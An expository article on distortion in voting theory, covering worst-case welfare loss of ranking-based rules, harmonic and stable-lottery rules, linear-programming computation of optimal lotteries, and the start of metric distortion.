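# Distortion in Voting and the Learning of Voting Rules from Samples

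## What distortion measures

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in the eighteenth century, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, it took off in the twentieth with Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Most of its voting rules use rankings, which show which of two options a voter prefers but not by how much. An option can therefore win because a slim majority mildly prefers it, even when a large minority would have gained a great deal from another.

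Distortion measures how bad that mistake can get. It is the largest possible ratio of the total benefit the best option would have brought to the total benefit the winner brings, across all strengths of preference that fit the rankings. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the measure in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (2006), and it is now commonly used in computational social choice, the branch of computer science that deals with voting.

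### Voters, rankings and voting rules

In the basic model, n voters must choose one of m alternatives, such as candidates for an office or dates for a meeting. Each voter ranks all the alternatives from best to worst, without ties. The list of all n rankings is the preference profile. A voting rule, which many papers call a social choice function, takes a preference profile and returns one alternative.

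Much of the theory concerns scoring rules. A scoring rule consists of m numbers, $s_1$ to $s_m$. An alternative gets $s_k$ points from every voter who ranks it k-th, and the alternative with the highest total wins. Plurality uses (1, 0, ..., 0), so only first places count. The Borda count uses (m − 1, m − 2, ..., 0), so each step up a ballot is worth one more point. Under k-approval, each voter gives one point to each of their top k alternatives and none to the rest.

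In an election with 100 voters and three alternatives, 51 voters rank the alternatives a, b, c, and 49 rank them b, a, c. Plurality elects a by 51 points to 49. The Borda count also elects a, by 151 points to 149, with c on zero. Under 2-approval, a and b tie at 100 points each, so the rule needs a way to break the tie.

All three rules are deterministic, meaning that the ballots alone determine the winner. A randomized rule assigns each alternative a probability, and a lottery with those probabilities picks the winner. Tossing a fair coin between a and b is a randomized rule for this election. Few electorates would accept it, but lotteries offer protection against the worst case.

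### The utilities behind the rankings

The model now needs a measure of strength of preference. Suppose each voter i attaches to each alternative x a number $u_i(x) \geq 0$, her utility for x. The list of all voters' utilities is the utility profile, $\vec u$. The social welfare of an alternative is the sum of all voters' utilities for it:

$$\text{sw}(x, \vec u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x).$$

The voting rule takes only a preference profile as input, not these utilities, and many utility profiles could have produced it. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* that the voters may not know their utilities either. A utility profile is consistent with a preference profile if no voter ranks an alternative above one that gives her higher utility. Equal utilities are consistent with either order, so a voter who is indifferent between a,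 b and c may still have submitted the ballot a, b, c, and the worst cases use such ballots.

The simplest example, which opens the survey by Anshelevich and colleagues, has two alternatives, a and b, each preferred by half of the n voters. The ballots are symmetric, so a rule may as well elect a. But a's supporters may be nearly indifferent, with utility of about 1/2 for each alternative, while b's supporters have utility 1 for b and 0 for a. Then the welfare of a is about n/4 and the welfare of b is about 3n/4, so electing a loses about two thirds of the available welfare, and the ballots don't reveal this.

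### The definition

Write $\vec\sigma$ for a preference profile and $f$ for a voting rule. The distortion of $f$ on that one profile is

$$\text{dist}(f, \vec\sigma) = \sup_{\vec u \text{ consistent with } \vec\sigma} \; \frac{\max_x \text{sw}(x, \vec u)}{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{sw}(f(\vec\sigma), \vec u)\right]}.$$

The numerator is the welfare of the best alternative. The denominator is the welfare of the rule's choice, averaged over the lottery if the rule is randomized; for a deterministic rule the expectation sign makes no difference. The supremum (the least upper bound, which for most purposes one can read as "maximum") runs over all the utility profiles that could have produced these ballots. The distortion of the rule as a whole is its distortion on the worst preference profile:

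$$\text{dist}(f) = \max_{\vec\sigma} \; \text{dist}(f, \vec\sigma).$$

Distortion is at least 1, and a value of 1 means that the choice is optimal whatever the utilities are. A rule with distortion α always achieves at least 1/α of the optimal welfare. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) describes the framework as evaluating rules by their worst-case loss of efficiency.

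A rule can have very high overall distortion because of one unusual profile, even if its distortion is low on all the others. A rule that always elects the alternative with the lowest distortion on the given profile has the lowest possible distortion on every profile, and therefore the lowest overall. Shah (2022), in *Distortion in Social Choice & Beyond*, calls such rules instance-optimal.

### Why each voter's utilities add up to one

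The definition so far is too permissive. In the two-alternative example, multiplying the utilities of everyone who prefers b by a thousand leaves the ballots unchanged but raises the ratio from 3 to 2,001. Larger multipliers raise it without limit, so no deterministic rule has bounded distortion under this definition.

*Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) shows that lotteries help only a little. If every alternative is some voter's favourite, any lottery over the m alternatives must give at least one of them a probability of at most 1/m. If a voter who ranks that alternative first values it enormously, and all other utilities are close to zero, the ratio is at least about m. Choosing an alternative uniformly at random already guarantees a ratio of m without using the ballots, so with unrestricted utilities, knowing the rankings doesn't improve the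 worst case.

The usual remedy is the unit-sum assumption that each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Boutilier and colleagues describe this as giving voters equal pools of "utility points" to distribute. Without it, a voter who values only a, with utility 1, would have twice the influence on the optimum of a voter who values only b, with utility 1/2.

In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, Aziz collects seven reasons for assuming normalized utilities. Some are principled, such as the similarity to "one person, one vote". Another is that normalization prevents a voter from outweighing the others by reporting very large utilities. One of the technical reasons, which Aziz calls "self-serving", is that there is little hope of proving a good guarantee without normalization.

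The assumption preserves differences in intensity within a voter (she likes a five times as much as b) but removes differences between voters in how much the whole election matters to them. Someone whose livelihood depends on the outcome counts as much as someone with little at stake. Whether that is a defect or what equality among voters means depends on the application.

### The hundred voters

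In the election above, 51 voters rank a, b, c and 49 rank b, a, c. With unit-sum utilities, each possible choice has a definite distortion.

Suppose the rule elects a. Let x be the total utility that the 51 supporters of a give to a. They rank b below a, so they give b at most x. The other 49 voters can give b at most 1 each, and they may give a nothing. Hence the welfare of b is at most x + 49, the welfare of a is at least x, and the ratio is at most

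$$\frac{x + 49}{x} = 1 + \frac{49}{x}.$$

This ratio is largest when x is smallest. A voter whose three utilities add up to 1 must give her favourite at least 1/3, so x is at least 51/3 = 17, and the ratio is at most 66/17, or about 3.88. It reaches 66/17 when the 51 are indifferent among all three alternatives and the 49 care only about b. Every voter ranks c below a, so c can never have more welfare than a. The distortion of choosing a is therefore exactly 66/17.

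Choosing b does worst when the 49 voters are indifferent and the 51 care only about a. The welfare of a is then 51 + 49/3 = 202/3 and the welfare of b is 49/3, so the distortion of choosing b is 202/49, or about 4.12. Choosing c has infinite distortion, since all 100 voters may have utility 0 for it.

The table lists four of the many utility profiles that fit these ballots. Each triple gives a voter's utilities for a, b and c.

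| Each of the 51 | Each of the 49 | Welfare of a | Welfare of b | Best welfare ÷ welfare of a | Best welfare ÷ welfare of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 51 | 49 | 1 | 1.04 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 25.5 | 74.5 | 2.92 | 1 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0, 1, 0) | 17 | 66 | 3.88 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 67.3 | 16.3 | 1 | 4.12 |

A lottery helps because no row is bad for both a and b. A fair coin gives an expected welfare equal to the average of the two. If the better alternative has r times the welfare of the other, the ratio of the best welfare to that average is 2r/(r + 1). This grows with r, so the worst cases are again the last two rows. The ratio is 132/83, or about 1.59, in the third row and 404/251, or about 1.61, in the fourth. The coin's distortion is therefore about 1.61, well under half that of either fixed choice. Choosing a with a probability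 of 50.5% makes the two ratios roughly equal and lowers the distortion to about 1.60, the lowest any lottery can achieve on these ballots.

Shah applies the same method to a smaller case, in which two of three voters rank a first and one ranks b first. Electing a has distortion 5/2, and the formula above gives the same value, 1 + 1/(2/3).

The value 3.88 is a worst-case guarantee and a poor forecast. It occurs only when no one in the majority cares about the outcome and everyone in the minority cares about only one alternative. Boutilier and colleagues call worst-case analysis the least practical of the three models in their paper.

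The figures also depend on the normalization. Unit-range, a common alternative to unit-sum, sets each voter's utility to 1 for her favourite alternative and 0 for her least preferred. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Arrow credited the idea to Abraham Kaplan in 1951. Under unit-range, no voter can be indifferent among all the alternatives. In the worst case for electing a, the 51 voters like b as much as a, and the 49 get no utility from a. The welfare of b is then 100 against 51 for a, a ratio of 1.96. The worst-case ratio for electing b is 100/49, or 2.04. Electing a is the better choice under both normalizations, but the possible loss is roughly half as large under unit-range.

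### Where the measure came from

Procaccia and Rosenschein presented their paper in September 2006 at a workshop on cooperative information agents. Voting had become a popular way for autonomous programs to combine their preferences. Unlike a person, a program usually computes an exact utility for every candidate, but an election uses only the order in which it ranks them. Procaccia and Rosenschein wanted to know how much is lost when utilities are translated into rankings.

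In their model, each agent ranks the alternatives from highest to lowest utility. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio of the maximum social welfare to the winner's social welfare. They break ties in favour of the alternative with less welfare. 2-approval ties a and b on the hundred ballots, so this convention gives it the worse figure, 4.12.

Distortion is unbounded when utilities are unrestricted. Even if every voter's utilities have the same sum, some rules still have unbounded distortion. The Borda count is one of them, because it can elect an alternative that nobody ranks first, and that winner has zero welfare if all voters care only about their favourites.

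To get finite bounds for the well-known rules, they made the much stronger assumption that utilities equal Borda scores, so a voter's favourite has utility m − 1, the next m − 2, and so on down to 0. They called the resulting ratio misrepresentation. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010) report in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* that even under this assumption, most prominent rules have a distortion that grows linearly with m, and that plurality's is m − 1.

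This assumption seems to be little more than a stopgap. If utilities equal Borda scores, a ranking fully reveals how strongly a voter prefers each candidate. The Borda count is then perfect by construction, and for any other rule the ratio measures how far it departs from Borda. In the hundred-voter election, the welfare of a would be 151 and that of b 149, so electing a would lose no welfare. Caragiannis and Procaccia call the restriction "very strong", and Boutilier and colleagues call it extremely restrictive.

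The later papers replaced it with unit-sum utilities and used distortion differently. Procaccia and Rosenschein had proposed distortion as a criterion for comparing existing rules. Caragiannis and Procaccia kept the rules simple and looked for better ways to instruct agents to turn their utilities into votes. Boutilier and colleagues assumed that people rank alternatives in order of preference, and searched for the best rule for such ballots. Under unit-sum utilities, the best deterministic rules have distortion of order m² and the best randomized rules have distortion of order √m. A separate line of work derives preferences from distances between voters and alternatives.

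### Whether utilities can be added up

Distortion rests on three assumptions: people have numerical utilities, one person's utilities are comparable with another's, and the goal is to maximize the sum of utilities. Boutilier and colleagues state these assumptions openly and concede that none is valid in every setting.

The second is the one economists have attacked longest; Aziz traces the objection to Lionel Robbins in the 1930s. The standard theory of utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives a person's utilities from her choices among gambles. If she is indifferent between b for certain and a coin toss between a and c, then her utility for b is halfway between her utilities for a and c. But the theory does not fix the zero or the unit of each person's scale. Since nothing makes one person's unit equal to another's, the sum of utilities across people has no clear meaning.

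Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where the zero of the utility scale is set, and that choice is left open. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, stress that adding a constant to a welfare function changes the ratio of any outcome to the optimum. In the example with a hundred voters, the welfare totals in the worst case for a are 17 and 66, a ratio of 3.88. Adding 1 to every voter's utility for every alternative changes nobody's preferences, even among gambles, but it raises the totals to 117 and 166 and lowers the ratio to 1.42.

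Unit-sum utilities rule out such shifts by assumption, but Gonczarowski and Segev do not assume any normalization of that kind. They start from seven axioms, including that an alternative everyone prefers must count as less inefficient, and show that these determine one numerical measure of inefficiency, up to a global unit. Their work suggests that guarantees like those in the distortion literature are possible for a better-justified measure, though that measure would not be distortion.

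Even those who accept adding up utilities may question what the sum measures. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem gives conditions under which social welfare must be a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. *Fair Utilitarianism* recounts Sen and John Weymark's reply that this sum need not equal people's total well-being. A utility that represents someone's attitude to gambles may not measure how well off she is, and equating the two takes a separate argument, which several more recent papers have tried to supply.

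Refusing all comparisons between people also has drawbacks. Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more alternatives, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way around this result is to use richer information than rankings, including comparisons between people. Their argument supports making such comparisons in some form, but it doesn't show that the unit-sum scale is the right one.

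Aziz offers a way to keep part of the guarantee without comparing utilities between voters. Suppose an outcome achieves a fraction α of the maximum welfare under unit-sum utilities. Then, even if every voter's utility for another outcome is multiplied by α, that outcome cannot make some voter better off and none worse off. Otherwise, its total welfare times α would exceed the chosen outcome's total welfare, which contradicts the assumption. Multiplying one voter's utilities by a positive constant does not affect this property, so it holds however each voter's utilities are scaled.

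The property is far weaker than the welfare bound it comes from. In the hundred-voter election, a has the property for every α below 1 because 51 voters like nothing better than a. The property does not capture the loss described by the ratio 3.88, in which 49 voters with strong preferences are disappointed for the sake of 51 who are indifferent.

The defence by Boutilier and colleagues is more convincing because it is more modest. They claim only that the three assumptions hold, at least approximately, in many of the settings where voting methods are now used, such as recommender systems, web search, product design and e-commerce. Designers of auctions and other economic mechanisms routinely assume numerical valuations and maximize their sum. A program that picks a film for five friends is likewise meant to maximize their total satisfaction. The assumptions are much harder to defend for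 a constitutional referendum, and they do not try to.

If voters have utilities, a voting system can ask for them directly, as range voting does by having each voter grade the alternatives on a fixed scale such as 1 to 10. Boutilier and colleagues take the more common view that people are far more comfortable ranking. Behavioural economists have found that people struggle to construct utilities at all, that stating them precisely is a burden, and that comparing two options is much easier. Rankings can also often be obtained without asking voters, since a person's choices show which option she preferred but seldom by how much.

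For machines, the reason to vote instead of reporting utilities is limited bandwidth. Caragiannis and Procaccia imagine rovers on Mars that must agree on one of a million joint plans. A rover would need about 20 million bits to report a utility between one and a million for each plan, but only 20 bits to cast a plurality vote.

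## How much welfare rankings can lose in the worst case

Even under the unit-sum assumption, distortion grows with the number of alternatives, m. The best deterministic rules have distortion of order m², meaning that it stays between two constant multiples of m² as m grows. Rules that use lotteries can reduce this to order √m.

### Plurality

Caragiannis and Procaccia bounded plurality's distortion with a short counting argument. The n voters share out n first places among m alternatives, so the plurality winner has at least n/m of them. Each of those voters spreads a total utility of 1 over m alternatives and likes the winner best, so she gives it at least 1/m. The winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m². No alternative's welfare can exceed n, because no voter can give it more than 1. The ratio is at most

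$$\frac{n}{n/m^2} = m^2.$$

With fewer voters than alternatives, the plurality winner still has at least one first-place vote, so its welfare is at least 1/m and the distortion is at most nm. For five friends choosing among 100 films, this bound is 500, compared with m² = 10,000. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) gives plurality's distortion as on the order of min(n, m) · m, which covers both cases.

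The exact value is about half of m². Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, worked out which utilities do the most damage when a rule elects an alternative w and some rival x is the best. Voters who rank w first are indifferent among all m alternatives, so they give w only 1/m. Voters who prefer x to w divide their utility equally among x and everything they rank above x, and give w nothing. Everyone else cares only about a favourite that is neither w nor x. Writing plu(w) for the number of voters who rank w first, the distortion of electing w is

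$$1 + \frac{m}{\text{plu}(w)} \cdot \max_x \sum_{i \text{ prefers } x \text{ to } w} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_i(x)}.$$

For the hundred voters of the previous section, this gives 1 + 3 · 49/51 = 66/17 for electing a, as before.

If w is the plurality winner, any rival x has at most as many first places as w. A voter who ranks x first adds 1 to the sum, and any other voter who prefers x to w adds at most 1/2, so the sum is at most n/2. Since plu(w) is at least n/m, the distortion is at most 1 + m²/2. It equals this bound when all the alternatives tie for first places and x comes second on every ballot not headed by x or w. With 100 alternatives, plurality's distortion is 5,001.

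### Other deterministic rules

Counting the rankings more cleverly barely helps. Anshelevich and colleagues prove this with a set of ballots on which every choice of winner is bad. Two alternatives, y and z, are no one's favourite, and each of the other m − 2 is the favourite of n/(m − 2) voters. Half the voters rank y second and the other half rank z second. We assume m is even so that voters who share a favourite can also share a second choice.

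No voter ranks y or z first, so a rule that elects either has infinite distortion, because voters may value only their favourites. The rule must therefore elect one of the favourites, say w, whose supporters rank z second. If those supporters value all the alternatives equally and no one else values w, its welfare is only n/(m(m − 2)). The n/2 voters who rank y second may value y and their favourite at 1/2 each, which gives y a welfare of more than n/4. The ratio is 1 + m(m − 2)/4, or 2,451 for 100 alternatives, so no deterministic rule can improve on plurality's 5,001 by much more than a factor of two.

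Caragiannis and Procaccia instruct their software agents how to turn utilities into plurality votes. If such an instruction is deterministic, the distortion is still of order m². When a voter has utility 1/2 for each of two alternatives, the instruction must send her vote to one of them. Across all such pairs, some alternative a loses at least half of its m − 1 pairings. If most voters value a at 1/2 but vote for one of the rivals that beat it, a can get no votes even though its welfare is a constant fraction of n. The winner can be an alternative whose few supporters spread their utility thinly over about m/2 alternatives.

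If each agent votes at random, choosing each alternative with a probability equal to her utility for it, almost all of the loss disappears in a large electorate. An alternative's expected number of votes is then exactly its welfare. Caragiannis and Procaccia prove that the distortion is bounded by a constant once n is of order m ln m, and that it approaches 1 when n is at least m². A ballot that names one alternative can therefore carry enough information about intensity, provided that voters know their utilities and randomize their votes. Human voters who rank options honestly do neither, so the randomness has to come from the voting rule.

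### A winner nobody ranks first

The formula above divides by the winner's first places, which is why the Borda count, whose winner may have none, has unbounded distortion. Suppose 99 voters rank four alternatives as follows:

- 33 voters: a, c, b, d
- 33 voters: b, c, d, a
- 33 voters: d, c, a, b

Borda elects c with 198 points, against 132 for each of the others, although nobody ranks c first.

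Many other rules share this problem. 2-approval also elects c, with 99 points to 33. In head-to-head contests c beats each rival by 66 votes to 33, so c is the Condorcet winner (the candidate who wins all such contests), and every rule that elects a Condorcet winner when there is one also chooses c. Most people would probably call c a sensible compromise, and Borda is the best possible rule for some distributions of utilities. The distortion is infinite here because the denominator of the ratio can reach zero, so it is weak evidence that c is a bad choice.

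Caragiannis and colleagues therefore also study regret, which uses a difference instead of a ratio. It is the largest possible gap between the best alternative's welfare and the winner's, divided by the number of voters. In this election, choosing c has a regret of 1/3, because only 33 voters prefer any given rival to c, and each of them loses at most 1. Choosing a has a regret of 4/9, because d's welfare could exceed a's by 44. Minimizing regret thus selects c, while minimizing distortion selects a, b or d, each of which has a distortion of 19/3. In their experiments on choosing several alternatives at once, the rule that minimizes regret did better on average than every other rule they tried, including the one that minimizes distortion, even when they measured the results by distortion.

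### What no lottery can avoid

Boutilier and colleagues show a limit to how much lotteries can help. Suppose √m is a whole number and the voters form √m equal groups, each with a different favourite. The rest of each ranking can be anything.

Whatever lottery a rule uses on these ballots, its probabilities for the √m favourites add up to at most 1. So at least one of them, say x, has a probability of at most 1/√m. Now suppose that the voters in x's group have utility 1 for x and 0 for everything else, while all the other voters are indifferent and give every alternative 1/m. The welfare of x is at least n/√m, from its own group, and at most 2n/√m once the small contributions of the others are included. Every other alternative has welfare of at most n/m. The lottery's expected welfare is therefore at most

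$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac{2n}{\sqrt m} + \frac{n}{m} = \frac{3n}{m},$$

and the distortion is at least

$$\frac{n/\sqrt m}{3n/m} = \frac{\sqrt m}{3}.$$

For 100 alternatives, this is about 3.3. The argument rounds generously, though. With 1,000 voters in ten groups of 100, x has a welfare of 100 + 900/100 = 109 and every other alternative has 9. A lottery that gives x a 10% chance has an expected welfare of 19, so the ratio is about 5.7. Caragiannis and colleagues choose the number of groups to make the ratio as large as possible and get

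$$\frac{(\sqrt m + 1)^2}{2\sqrt m + 1}.$$

For 100 alternatives, the best number is 11 groups and the bound is 5.76.

### The harmonic scoring rule

To show that a lottery can come close to this limit, Boutilier and colleagues introduced the harmonic scoring rule, under which a voter gives 1 point to her favourite, 1/2 to her second choice, 1/3 to her third, and so on down to 1/m. If a voter ranks x in position k, her utility for each of the k − 1 alternatives above x is at least her utility for x. Her utilities add up to 1, so her utility for x is at most 1/k. The welfare of x is the sum of the voters' utilities for it, so it is always at most the harmonic score of x, sc(x).

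Each voter gives 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m points in total, which is at most ln m + 1, so the alternatives' scores sum to at most n(ln m + 1).

The lottery combines two methods. It tosses a fair coin. On heads, it picks an alternative uniformly at random, and on tails, it picks one with a probability proportional to its harmonic score. Let x be the best alternative. The proof compares its score with a threshold,

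$$T = n\sqrt{\frac{\ln m + 1}{m}}.$$

Suppose that sc(x) is at least T. Then the lottery picks x itself often enough. Its probability is at least

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{T}{n(\ln m+1)} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{m(\ln m+1)}},$$

and the expected welfare is at least this probability times the welfare of x.

Now suppose that sc(x) is below T. Then the welfare of x is below T too, so there is not much to lose. Each voter's utilities average 1/m, so a uniformly random alternative has an expected welfare of n/m. The lottery makes such a choice half the time and therefore achieves at least n/(2m). The ratio is less than

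$$\frac{T}{n/(2m)} = 2\sqrt{m(\ln m+1)}.$$

The distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)) in both cases. For 100 alternatives, the threshold is about 0.237n, an alternative that scores above it wins with a probability of at least 2.1%, and the distortion is at most about 47. This is well above the lower bound of 5.76, but it is about one-fiftieth of the lowest distortion any deterministic rule can guarantee.

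Caragiannis and colleagues think that randomized rules suit repeated decisions, well-informed voters, and software agents that have no preference about how the outcome is chosen. The probabilities can also stand for shares of a budget or of time, in which case no lottery is needed.

### Stable lotteries

Boutilier and colleagues also built a more intricate lottery with distortion of order √m · log* m. The iterated logarithm log* m is the number of times the logarithm must be applied repeatedly, starting from m, before the result is 1 or less. With logarithms to base 2, it is only 5 when m is 2^65,536. The remaining gap therefore had no practical importance, but it was still open in both the 2012 and 2015 versions of their paper.

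*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) closed the gap with an idea from the theory of electing committees. If n voters elect a committee with k seats, a group of n/k voters has a fair claim to one of them. A committee is stable if, for every alternative outside it, fewer than n/k voters prefer that alternative to every member. In the 99-voter election above, the committee {a, c} is stable because 33 voters prefer b to both members and 33 prefer d to both, and 33 is less than 99/2.

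Some elections have no stable committee of size k, but Cheng and colleagues proved in 2020 that a stable lottery over committees of that size always exists. A lottery is stable if, for every alternative x, the expected number of voters who prefer x to the whole committee is below n/k. A short proof uses a game in which one player picks a lottery over committees and an opponent picks x. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the player does equally well moving first or moving second, after the opponent has committed to a lottery over alternatives. When moving second, the player can draw k alternatives independently from the opponent's lottery. Then x and the k members are k + 1 independent draws from the same lottery, so the chance that a given voter strictly prefers x to all the others is at most 1/(k + 1). The expected number of such voters is therefore at most n/(k + 1), which is below n/k.

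The voting rule, called the Stable Lottery Rule, uses committees of √m members. Half the time, it picks an alternative uniformly at random. Otherwise, it draws a committee from a stable lottery and picks one of its members at random.

The proof that its distortion is at most 2√m takes a few lines. Let x be the best alternative and add up the welfare of all the members of a committee. A voter who prefers some member to x gets at least as much from that member as from x. Each of the remaining voters can make the total fall short by at most 1, and a stable lottery has fewer than n/√m of them on average. The total is therefore at least sw(x) − n/√m on average, and one member drawn at random has an expected welfare of at least

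$$\frac{\text{sw}(x)}{\sqrt m} - \frac{n}{m}.$$

A uniformly random alternative has an expected welfare of n/m, which exactly cancels the subtracted term. Averaging the two halves therefore gives an expected welfare of at least sw(x)/(2√m). For 100 alternatives, this guarantees a distortion of at most 20, compared with 47 for the harmonic lottery.

The argument assumes only that no voter gives any alternative a utility above 1 and that each voter's utilities add up to at least 1. It therefore also covers unit-range utilities, where the harmonic lottery's distortion grows faster, roughly as m to the power 2/3. The harmonic lottery still has the advantage that no voter can raise her expected utility by misreporting her ranking. Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh proved in 2018 that every rule with this property has distortion of at least order √(m log m) under unit-sum utilities, so requiring the property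 adds the logarithmic factor.

Even √m is too large when there are very many alternatives. This is the case when language models are trained on human rankings of their possible responses, the application Ge and colleagues have in mind. They describe each alternative and each voter by d non-negative feature weights that add up to 1, and take the voter's utility to be the inner product of the two sets of weights. A modified stable lottery then achieves distortion of order √d, however many alternatives there are. Unit-sum utilities are the special case in which each alternative has its own feature. The model also handles duplicates better, because adding an exact copy of an alternative raises m, and with it every bound in terms of m, but leaves d unchanged.

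### The best lottery for the ballots at hand

A rule with low worst-case distortion can still lose more welfare than necessary on ordinary ballots. For the hundred voters of the previous section, the harmonic lottery gives c a 26% chance of winning, even though everyone ranks c last. Its distortion on those ballots is 2.03, while the best lottery achieves 1.60.

The best lottery minimizes the worst-case distortion over all utility profiles consistent with the votes, and there are infinitely many such profiles. Stated directly, the problem multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown utilities, which makes it quadratic and hard to solve. Boutilier and colleagues avoid these products with linear programming, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. For fixed probabilities, finding the most damaging utilities is itself a linear program, so they replace it with its dual, another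 linear program with the same optimal value. This removes the utilities and leaves a single linear program with on the order of nm² variables and constraints. This showed that the best lottery can be found in polynomial time, though the computation was still slow.

Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, found a smaller program by proving that, for any lottery and any ballots, some worst-case utility profile is dichotomous. In such a profile, each voter i has utility $1/r_i$ for each of her top $r_i$ alternatives and 0 for the rest. This holds because every unit-sum utility function is a weighted average of dichotomous ones. Utilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, are the average of (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The damage from a voter's utilities is linear in them, so one of the dichotomous functions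 must do at least as much damage as their average.

An adversary looking for the worst case then has to choose only one number r for each voter. Let $P_i(r)$ be the total probability that the lottery gives to voter i's top r alternatives. The lottery's distortion is at most d exactly when, for every alternative x,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le r \le m} \frac{1}{r}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\text{rank}_i(x) \le r] - d \cdot P_i(r)\Big) \le 0,$$

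where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if voter i ranks x among her top r and 0 otherwise. The product of d and the probabilities is the only obstacle to linearity. Treating each product as a single variable removes it, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the new variables add up to d, the quantity to minimize. The final program has a number of variables and constraints of order nm. For 1,000 voters and 50 alternatives, nm is 50,000 and nm² is 2.5 million.

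Suppose three voters submit the rankings a, b, c; b, a, c; and a, c, b. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues report that the best lottery picks a with probability about 59% and b with probability about 41%. Its distortion is about 1.545, which it reaches in two dichotomous profiles. In one, the two voters who rank a first care only about a, and the other voter is indifferent. In the other, the voter who ranks b first cares only about b, and the other two are indifferent.

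Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues timed both programs on 7,742 real sets of ballots from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. The median time was 51.6 seconds for the older program and 0.84 seconds for the new one. The new program finished within 22 seconds on 99% of the sets, while the older one failed to finish within an hour on 20 of them. On artificial ballots with 1,000 voters and 50 alternatives, the new program was about 11 to 32 times faster. The older program was faster only on some small instances in which the voters' preferences follow positions along a line. A separate algorithm computes the distortion of a given lottery without a linear program, in time of order nm log(nm).

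### Exact values for a few alternatives

Bounds such as 2√m describe how distortion grows with the number of alternatives m, and they can be far from the exact value when m is small, as it is in most elections. The lower bound √m/3 exceeds 1, the smallest possible distortion, only when there are more than nine alternatives. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues therefore computed exact worst cases for up to five alternatives, for rules that pick each alternative with a probability proportional to its score. Because worst cases are dichotomous, they needed to consider at most 2^m − 2 types of voter, and the unknowns are the fractions of the electorate that belong to each type. The resulting optimization problem is quadratic and non-convex, and they conjecture that it is computationally intractable in general.

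In the table, "harmonic" means choosing in proportion to harmonic scores alone, and "half harmonic, half uniform" is the lottery of Boutilier and colleagues.

| Lottery | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any lottery | 1.500 | 1.835 | 2.092 | 2.303 |
| Best score-proportional lottery | 1.500 | 1.870 | 2.188 | 2.474 |
| Harmonic | 1.556 | 1.987 | 2.354 | 2.682 |
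| Borda | 1.522 | 2.000 | 2.556 | 3.148 |
| Half harmonic, half uniform | 1.714 | 2.276 | 2.751 | 3.173 |
| Plurality | 1.522 | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |

With five alternatives, the half-and-half lottery has a distortion of 3.17, less than half of the 7.2 that the general bound allows. Among score-proportional lotteries, it has the best rate of growth in distortion as the number of alternatives increases, but with five or fewer it is worse than harmonic scores alone or even Borda scores. The uniform half protects against cases in which many alternatives each have a little support, but with so few alternatives it does more harm than good. A committee with a shortlist of three to five would get a better worst-case guarantee from the plain harmonic lottery, or from the slightly better scores found in the search for the best rule. For five alternatives, these scores are roughly 0.66, 0.21, 0.09,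 0.04 and 0, which favour first places more heavily than harmonic scores do.

For deterministic scoring rules, the paper gives a best distortion of 3 for two alternatives and 5.5 for three, both of which plurality achieves, in line with its distortion of 1 + m²/2. The paper's figures for four and five alternatives, 8.33 and 11.42, are too low. Its rule for four alternatives assigns scores of 0.65, 0.26, 0.09 and 0. In the 99-voter election above, this rule elects c, which gets 0.26 points per voter against about 0.247 for each of the others. Nobody ranks c first, so the distortion is infinite. The error comes from assuming that all voters who prefer the winner to the best alternative have a utility of at least 1/m for the winner, which is guaranteed only for those who rank it first. Because the calculation left out some bad cases, its figures are still approximate lower limits. The best deterministic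 scoring rule therefore has a distortion between about 8.3 and plurality's 9 for four alternatives, and between about 11.4 and 13.5 for five.

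## Distortion when preferences follow distances

Under unit-sum utilities, the worst-case distortion of even the best rules grows with the number of alternatives. In 2015 Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl replaced that assumption with a geometric one, in which voters prefer closer alternatives. Some rules then have a distortion bound that does not depend on the number of alternatives.

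Their model comes from spatial theories of politics, which place voters and politicians on a map of opinions. Voters and alternatives are points in one space, and voter i's cost for alternative x is the distance d(i, x) between them. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Each voter ranks the alternatives from nearest to farthest, and the rule sees only the rankings. The social cost of x is

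$$\text{SC}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d(i, x).$$

The metric distortion of a rule is the largest ratio of the (expected) social cost of its choice to the lowest social cost of any alternative, over all rankings and all distances that fit them. The cost of the rule's choice is now in the numerator because lower costs are better.

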